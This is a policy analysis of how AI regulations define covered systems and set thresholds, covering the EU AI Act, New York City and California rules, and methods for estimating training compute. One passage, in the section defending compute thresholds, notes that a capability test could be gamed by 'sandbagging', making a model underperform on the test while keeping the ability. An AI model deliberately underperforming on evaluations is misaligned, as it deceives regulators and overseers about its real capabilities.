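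Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object to using compute at either level. Legislators first built the Act around a definition of AI systems that favoured no particular technology, then added the rules for models when large general-purpose ones appeared during the negotiations. The authors think a single number based on one way of building models could soon become a poor proxy for risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input, though the authors take sole responsibility for its views. Their objection seems to me weaker for deciding whether a model is general-purpose than for judging risk, because the Commission lets evidence about what a model can do override the number.

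### High-risk systems and their intended use

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Or its intended purpose may be one of the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and border control. A system intended for an unlisted use in one of these areas is not high-risk under the Annex.

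The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, the credit entry concerns people, so it covers a tool designed to assess the finances of both people and companies, but not one designed to assess only companies. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market.

A definition based on the provider's own description is easy to exploit, and the draft closes off several ways of doing so. One would be to put a person in charge of the system to avoid high-risk status. The European Commission takes the view that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so cannot remove that status. A tool that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter checks every ranking. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted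 a system from the requirement.

Providers can use a limited exemption, which the Commission calls a filter, if they show, for example, that a system performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed. The degree of human involvement can help prove this. But the exemption is never available for systems that profile people.

A provider also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts. Suppose it sells one program that extracts facts from CVs, another that scores them and a third that drafts rejection letters. If their combined purpose or joint output materially influences decisions about individual applicants, the Commission would judge them as a single system, even if the extraction program could have qualified for the exemption on its own. The same goes for AI agents that carry out linked actions towards a high-risk purpose.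 A preparatory function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results into the decision.

General-purpose products, such as chatbots, are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for almost everything. The draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product screening job applicants. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that providers who mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing may find it hard to overcome. That reading seems right, and the presumption could cover a great many chatbots. The American appeals court similarly classified Ford's vans as cargo vehicles despite their rear seats.

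The draft is not binding and may change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. A provider that determines in December 2026 that its system is high-risk therefore does not have to act on it yet. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

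A definition can depend on what a system can foreseeably produce as well as on its intended purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on selling such systems applies if producing these images is the intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Describing a product as a general image editor therefore doesn't exempt it.

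### The narrower meaning of "safety component"

The same regulation changed which parts of a product count as safety components. Previously, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. Legislators concluded that the original definition was too unclear and risked covering systems that posed little danger.

The new text defines a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and similar functions. But another paragraph brings back in any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

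The Commission gives the example of AI that adjusts the combustion in a household gas boiler to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault in it could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. An AI that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst a fault could cause is a cold house or a large bill.

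The European Commission analyzed that example under the old definition, in a draft published two months before the regulation, and the new definition appears to give the same answer. The amendment largely wrote the Commission's existing reading into law, so it probably helps providers of convenience features more by removing doubt than by changing the result.

The rule may now be unclear about systems that endanger only property. The main definition still mentions danger to property, but the paragraph that restores dangerous systems mentions only health and safety. The two provisions seem to conflict if, for example, a fault in an optimisation program could flood an empty warehouse but hurt nobody.

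Two other changes remove products more clearly. An independent assessment no longer counts toward classifying a product's AI as high-risk if it is required solely because of risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health and safety. Mondaq notes that AI-enabled machinery now falls mainly under the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add the relevant AI requirements by August 2028.

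### New York City's hiring tools

New York City took nearly the opposite approach to human involvement. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

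The law covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly, to include only cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

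This produces odd results. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and work experience 30% each. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the other two factors. If the employer drops work experience and gives the score 45% and the interview 55%, the law no longer applies, even though the score now has more weight.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires, searching much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

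The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers that published nothing were breaking the law. Such an employer might use no automated tool, might use one but give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might be covered and ignoring its duties. Outsiders can't tell which, because the relevant facts are inside the company and the law lets employers judge for themselves whether they are covered without telling anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation. Whichever explanation is correct, the study is still strong evidence of how little information reached the public.

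A later official audit suggests that at least some of the silence was non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Applicants may not be able to tell when an employer is using such a tool, which would help explain why the department had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors' figure covers only those 32 companies, so it can't be applied to the 391 employers in the study.

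The EU partly addresses this problem. A provider that uses the filter to exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III must still register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept that duty but simplified the form. Regulators can therefore see which providers have claimed the exemption, but not which ones decided that their system had no listed use.

### California's automated decisions

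The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed a broad definition in 2024 but later adopted a narrow one. The proposal covered technology that processes personal information and either replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, for example by producing output that a person uses as a key factor in a decision. It would have covered scoring software that a manager relied on heavily, even if she made the final decision herself.

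The final rules, adopted in 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a token signature is not enough. Businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

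California's definition is narrower than New York City's in one respect, because careful review by a recruiter takes a tool outside it. In New York City, an employer that gives a tool's score the most weight is covered even if a recruiter reviews every case carefully. A business can therefore avoid the Californian rules by adding a competent reviewer, which may be what the regulator wants. But it is hard to check that the review is real, because a recruiter with two hundred applications to read in a morning may have the required knowledge and authority and still approve whatever the software recommends.

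## Choosing what to measure

After defining the models a law covers, legislators often need a quantity to determine which developers owe the heavier duties. They could use a company's headcount, the compute used to train a model, the model's test scores or its number of users, and each choice would cover a different group of companies. For example, a rule based on headcount would miss a start-up with fifty staff whose model millions of people use. Most AI laws with a threshold use training compute, but researchers disagree about how well it tracks danger.

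### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure:

- **The developer**, for example its number of employees. American workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records.
- **The cost of building the model**, in money, data, energy or computation. Training compute belongs here.
- **The model itself**, usually through tests of what it can do. A comparable rule outside AI limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which laboratories can test.
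- **The model's impact**, for example its number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

One recommendation is to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the law. A law that aims to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few staff, and one that aims to prevent misuse could test models for dangerous abilities. A law meant to limit disruption to society could consider how widely people use a model. Training compute doesn't directly match any of these purposes, but legislators use it as a stand-in for capability, misuse and wide use all at once.

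A stand-in can be the better choice if the quantity that matters is impractical to measure. Bommasani and colleagues propose three tests of practicality. The first is when the developer learns the figure, since developers can't follow a rule about training data if they find out only after release that it applied to them. The second is how easy the figure is to measure, which depends partly on whether experts agree on a method. The third is whether outsiders can check it. New York City's hiring law fails the third test because employers decide privately whether it covers them.

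| What the threshold measures | When does the developer know the figure? | How easy is it to measure? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (employees, revenue) | Before training | Easy, from payroll and accounts | Often, from company filings |
| Cost (training compute) | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Fairly easy, with established methods | Yes, if data-centre operators share usage records |
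| Model (score on a test of hacking skill) | After training | Hard, because experts disagree about the tests | Yes, if they have access to the model and the skill to repeat the test |
| Impact (monthly users) | After release | Easy for a company that hosts the model, hard for one that gives it away | Hardly, because the hosts hold the data |

Headcount does well on all three tests and would be easy to apply, but it has little to do with risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fairly few employees when the group reported in 2025. A size threshold would also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

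### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure by linking it to potential harm through three correlations. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and rely on them in more important settings.

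Training compute is only loosely linked to what a model can do and to the risk it poses. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly add or subtract. Performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who knew only the compute could have predicted the model's loss fairly well, but not the sudden improvement in arithmetic. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

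They still prefer compute, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and so can, for example, tighten security early enough to stop someone stealing the model during training.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold normally gets a weaker model, so little is lost if the rule doesn't cover it. But if the rule used a capability test, the developer could make the model do badly on it while keeping the ability, which researchers call "sandbagging".

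High compute thresholds also spare most small developers without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Few universities or start-ups could afford runs of that size.

Heim and Koessler think outsiders can check compute more easily than capability, because a cloud company can count the operations a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. Bommasani and colleagues point out, however, that outsiders can rerun a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Which is easier probably depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. A cloud company can confirm how much compute its customers used. If the developer owns its data centres, no outside supplier has those records, so it may be simpler to test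 the finished model, provided the developer gives access to it.

### Why the link to risk may not last

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her central claim, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". If she is right, a compute threshold written into law would soon stop identifying the models that legislators had in mind.

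Efficiency is the easiest part of the problem to quantify. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two and a half years, so a developer could build an equally capable model and stay far below the European threshold. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a large one, to get similar abilities with much less compute.

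Two models trained with the same number of operations can also differ greatly because one learned from better text. Court documents from a lawsuit against Meta suggest how much developers value good data. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) says the documents revealed that Meta trained on a pirated library of books because it could not match GPT-4 without it.

Hooker's other objection is that training compute doesn't reflect improvements made after training. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by having it reason in steps, generate many answers and keep the best, or look up documents. However much these methods improve what the model can do, its training compute stays the same.

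Heim and Koessler accept much of this but expect the link to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also distinguish industry-wide progress from evasion by one company. With the algorithms available at a given time, a developer can't cut its compute without losing capability, even if better algorithms will let everyone use less next year.

### A filter corrects only one kind of error

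Hooker's objections apply most strongly to rules that use compute alone to determine which models need safeguards. Suppose a law required a safeguard for every model above 10^25 FLOP and for none below it. Within a few years, the law would treat two equally dangerous models differently because one developer had used newer algorithms. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, so they don't defend such a rule. They complain that Hooker's essay misdescribes existing laws, which mostly use compute as a first filter.

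If a first filter catches a harmless model, the regulator can exempt it after further tests. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to run those tests. Unlike the American states, the EU can still cover such a model, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Efficiency gains and distillation mostly cause misses, so they remain a serious objection to using compute even as a first filter.

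*The role of compute thresholds* offers a partial answer. The developers with the most compute will probably reach a new capability first, and others will follow as efficiency improves. If regulators watch the leaders, society can study the capability and prepare defences before those others have it. This helps if a defence is possible, as when companies can repair the software flaws that a model has learned to find, but it helps much less if preparing the defence takes longer than two and a half years.

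Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, suggests using other measures alongside or instead of compute, changing thresholds over time, and setting clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere would have to comply with threshold rules, so it has an interest in their design. Most of its suggestions could be combined with a compute threshold in a larger scheme, which is close to what Heim and Koessler propose. The two sides disagree more about how much a threshold achieves by itself.

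### Computation at the time of use

Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. For years it mattered little to the debate over what to measure, because a single answer took very little compute compared with training. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's charts showed that o1 did better on difficult mathematics with more computation per answer, as well as with more training.

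Ord uses an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute is below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, even though it performs like a model that would be above both.

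That example is within the estimated range but depends on a favourable rate. A ten-thousandfold increase is four tenfold steps. At the low end of the estimate, each step has the same effect as tripling the training compute, so the model would perform as if it had been trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still match models above the European threshold, but not those above the American one. The example also requires that the gains not level off before the fourth step.

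Heim and Koessler, whose paper predates o1, expected improvements after training to be incremental and unlikely to let a model match others trained with several orders of magnitude more compute. Evidence from 2025 makes that prediction look weaker but doesn't refute it. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computation than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and achieved much better results. But the two are different models, so better training may explain part of the improvement. Ord also thinks that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, though he doesn't base this on a controlled comparison.

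How much inference scaling raises risk depends on how many good answers someone needs. A company that serves millions of customers could not afford to spend 10,000 times more on every request, but someone who wants help with a chemical weapon may need only a few answers and could pay for a lot of computation on each. Inference scaling therefore weakens compute thresholds most for rare, deliberate misuse, which is one of the main dangers these laws address.

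Developers can also use heavy inference during training by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best answers and training a new model on them. Ord points out that this computation counts toward the training compute total under the AI Act, so the threshold would still cover the new model. He worries that, because the European duties start when a company places a model on the market, it could make its models much more capable internally without anyone outside knowing.

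Ord's conclusions became milder during 2025. In the abstract of a February version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he wrote that rapid scaling of the compute used to run models would "derail" governance based on training compute. By October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures, and that regulators need not abandon them. The models with the most training compute also benefit from extra inference, so they will probably remain the most capable. That is a good reason to keep watching the largest models, but it doesn't help regulators find smaller models that have become dangerous.

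He considers two fixes. A law could cover models above 10^26 FLOP and also those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to use a lot of inference. This would close part of the gap, but it would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear. Or regulators could rely more on capability tests that give the model a large inference budget. The EU could do this under the existing Act, and its code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account. California would have to change SB 53 first.

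Legislators have adopted neither fix. New York and Illinois settled their definitions in 2026, well after reasoning models had become common, and both count only the operations used to train and fine-tune a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, still lists inference among the things current thresholds miss.

### Reach as an alternative

A model can also matter because many people use it. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model that has not crossed the compute threshold. The list includes the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests. It also includes the model's reach, measured by its number of registered end users and its impact on the EU market. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have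 a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

This presumption is weaker than the one for compute, because passing 10,000 business users satisfies only one criterion on the Commission's list. The figure may also be easy to reach, because "made available to" seems to include businesses that could use the model but don't. A large cloud company might therefore pass 10,000 on the day it adds a model to its catalogue.

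*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) explains how regulators could measure reach. The researchers wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but do not speak for the Commission. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They exclude people who only read an article that a model wrote, because counting them would put nearly everyone online within reach of the major models.

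Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. A chatbot that argued against AI regulation whenever someone asked about it might sway a few users slightly, but with millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model were not especially capable. They think such harms are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, since reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but are almost certainly happening already. Reach therefore can't replace compute as a way of finding models that might help someone build a weapon.

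Under their proposal, every company that hosts a model for more than a minimum number of people would report its number of users each month. A user would be anyone who had sent the model more than a set number of requests, so a single visit to a website would not count. The regulator would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect that threshold to be in the millions of users, far above the Annex's 10,000 businesses, though the two figures measure different things. Because nobody yet has the data to set the numbers, companies would start reporting several months before the threshold took effect.

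Counting users is harder for models that other software calls through a programming interface, because one registered customer may be an app with a million users. The proposal would make the app's operator report as well. That counts some people twice, but the authors expect the effect to be negligible. They reject public indicators such as downloads and news coverage, which can't show how many people used a model in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model is answering them.

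The companies would therefore have to supply the numbers, and outsiders could not easily check them. A model's status might also change from month to month with its popularity. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

The Act is also unclear about whether reach alone could be enough to designate a model. One of its recitals treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If the Commission designated a popular model with unremarkable capabilities, its provider could cite that definition in court. Some of the resulting duties would also fail to address the problem, since protecting a model from theft does not reduce its political bias.

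### Thresholds in dollars

A threshold based on money seems simpler, and it spares small companies more directly than one based on operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a threshold of more than $100 million in training costs, in addition to 10^26 operations. But the amount of training a fixed sum buys changes with chip prices.

Heim and Koessler's cost estimates assume that a developer can rent an Nvidia H100, an advanced chip, for $1.80 an hour, an assumption they call optimistic. They also cite research that the computation a dollar buys from chips used for machine learning doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate continued from their 2024 prices, the figures would change as follows.

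| Time since the estimate | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.4 × 10^26 | $70 million |
| 2.1 years | 2.9 × 10^26 | $35 million |
| 4.2 years | 5.7 × 10^26 | $17.5 million |
| 7 years | 1.4 × 10^27 | $7 million |

As chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold would exempt larger and larger training runs, while a fixed threshold in operations would cover smaller and smaller budgets. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) therefore projects that any fixed compute threshold will cover more models every year. SB 1047 required a model to meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so falling chip prices would have made the cost threshold increasingly decide which models the bill covered. At the prices in the table, the cost threshold would have decided this from the start.

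The drift is even faster when measured by capability. If algorithmic efficiency also keeps doubling every nine months, $100 million will buy the equivalent of about three and a half times as much training each year as the year before. A legislature that chose the figure to catch dangerous models would have to keep lowering it, though it could leave the figure alone if it mainly wanted to exempt small companies.

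Prices can also rise, for example during a chip shortage, and a dollar threshold would then cover training runs that would have been exempt a year earlier. Costs differ between companies too, because some negotiate discounts or use their chips more efficiently. Unless the law sets a standard price, two developers could perform the same 10^26 operations, one for $110 million and the other for $90 million, and a $100 million threshold would cover only the one that paid more.

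## Counting the compute used to train a model

A threshold in operations would treat those two developers alike if they counted the same way. Every declared total is an estimate, because the number of operations a chip performs depends on its drivers, its instruction set and the software that translates the training program for it. Developers calculate the total either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips they used and how long those ran. The two results usually agree to within a factor of two, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Larger differences can arise when developers include different operations in the total.

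### Estimating from parameters and data

The first method needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

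Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the same text. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text. A fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 for Llama, only about 6% more, because Meta used very long texts for only about 5% of the training. They recommend the short formula for most models, but not for one trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

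The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, but limits it to "large" models. A footnote defines a model as large if it has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This test excludes almost no models, since one with a billion parameters would pass even with an input of a billion tokens. The footnote is probably a mistake, because the research paper the Commission cites compares the input with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the parameter count.

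D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model makes 164 passes over 61 billion training tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

P needs more care. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion parameters, but activates only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so they are the ones to count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

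6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the European threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

### Estimating from chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%.

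DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, which is N × L. The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations a second, the figure the Commission uses for the H100. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The parameter method gives 3.3 × 10^24, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. This is an ordinary value, so DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other.

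The check is less straightforward than it looks, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. The estimate depends heavily on which peak and which utilisation one assumes:

| Assumed utilisation | With the 16-bit peak (989 trillion/s) | With the 8-bit peak (1,979 trillion/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
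| 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

All the estimates use the same chip-hours, yet the highest is six times the lowest and exceeds the European threshold. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the number format in which the training ran. With the 8-bit peak, matching the parameter method's estimate requires a utilisation of only about 17%, which is outside the typical range. This doesn't necessarily indicate an error, since part of the work ran in slower formats. A utilisation figure is therefore useful only together with the peak speed it refers to.

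The Commission's compute estimate for one of the models behind its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models depends on a guess about utilisation. The Commission knew that the model, an image generator, had taken 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's A100, and assumed 50% utilisation and a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip. These figures give a total just above 10^23 operations. At 40% utilisation, the total would have been about 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

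The European Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and compare their average with the threshold. Among 23 models for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The body of the study recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower unless the estimates are equal, so a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose one. If one estimate is 8 × 10^24 and the other is 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the European threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24,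 below it.

### What belongs in the total

Training a modern model involves much more than a single run over a body of text. Four documents contain rules, or at least some wording, on which parts of training to count.

Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used for all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. It names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

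The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) builds on the recital. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For other models, including those near the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably a mistake.

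Erben and colleagues propose to count computation by default. In doubtful cases, they would count it if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

Under California's *SB 53*, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The statute gives no further detail.

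| Activity | Recital 111 | Commission's annex (10^25 threshold) | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Counts, unless the data are public | Excluded if other models could use the data | Not addressed |
| Training a larger model for distillation | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded, but running it can count | Not addressed |
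| Training models that are later merged | Not addressed | Counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once | Not addressed |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that grades answers | Not addressed | Excluded | Usually excluded | Not addressed |
| Failed and discarded runs | Not addressed | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded | Not addressed |

### Reinforcement learning and the AlphaGo Zero case

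Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, or up to 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also argued that recalculating the total each time somebody fine-tuned the model would be impractical. But they acknowledged that changes made after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

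The argument that later training uses too little compute to matter has become weaker. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on later training. Their study, which Heim co-wrote, counts later training whenever it changes the final parameters.

Much of the later training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the scored attempts. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token the model writes. The formula 6 × P × D omits these operations if D counts only the tokens used for training.

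Counting only the operations that adjust a model's parameters would miss more than 99% of the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program learned entirely by playing against itself. To choose a move, it searched through possible continuations of the game, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Adjusting its parameters in light of that move took about 10^11.

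Erben and colleagues would also count the searches, because AlphaGo Zero generated its training positions by playing at its own current level, and those positions would have been much less useful for training a different program. The Commission's rules also seem to count the compute for a language model's attempts. These attempts are private data generated by a model, and the annex counts the compute used to generate such data even if the developer later discards some of it.

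To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. This allowance is generous near a threshold, since a developer that counts 9 × 10^24 operations could have used almost 1.125 × 10^25.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has written. Everyone counts the compute used to train a new model on them. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the model that wrote them, but they disagree about whether to count the compute used to run that model.

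The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data are not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other text on the internet. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its dataset.

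Erben and colleagues prefer to treat generating reusable data like any other dataset preparation. They also don't want a company that makes its own data to have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which makes their position hard to defend as a reading of the AI Act.

Those who object to counting the compute used to generate training data have a stronger practical argument. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed. A company that built a similar dataset privately would have to estimate how much compute other companies' models used to write the answers, without knowing how many parameters those models have.

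Distillation causes larger differences. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and uses Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher for every token. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the teacher adds about 8.1 × 10^23, and training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25. The student's total is below both European thresholds if only its own training counts, between them if running the teacher also counts, and above both if training the teacher counts too.

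Under the annex, providers need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues leave it out too, but they count the compute used to run the teacher when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines count the original model's compute toward both distilled versions and quantised ones, whose parameters are stored with fewer bits. This makes sense for a quantised model, because its parameters are a compressed copy of the original's, but it conflicts with the annex for a distilled model.

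Under this exclusion, if a developer keeps a very large model to itself and releases only a distilled version, the released model's declared compute will reveal little about how the developer achieved that model's performance. But counting the large model's compute in full would put even a tiny distilled model with modest abilities above the threshold.

### Merged models, auxiliary models and failed runs

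Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several trained models into one model. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters. It also counts the compute used to train an old model when a developer starts a new model from its parameters, so the developer can't reset the count by declaring a new run.

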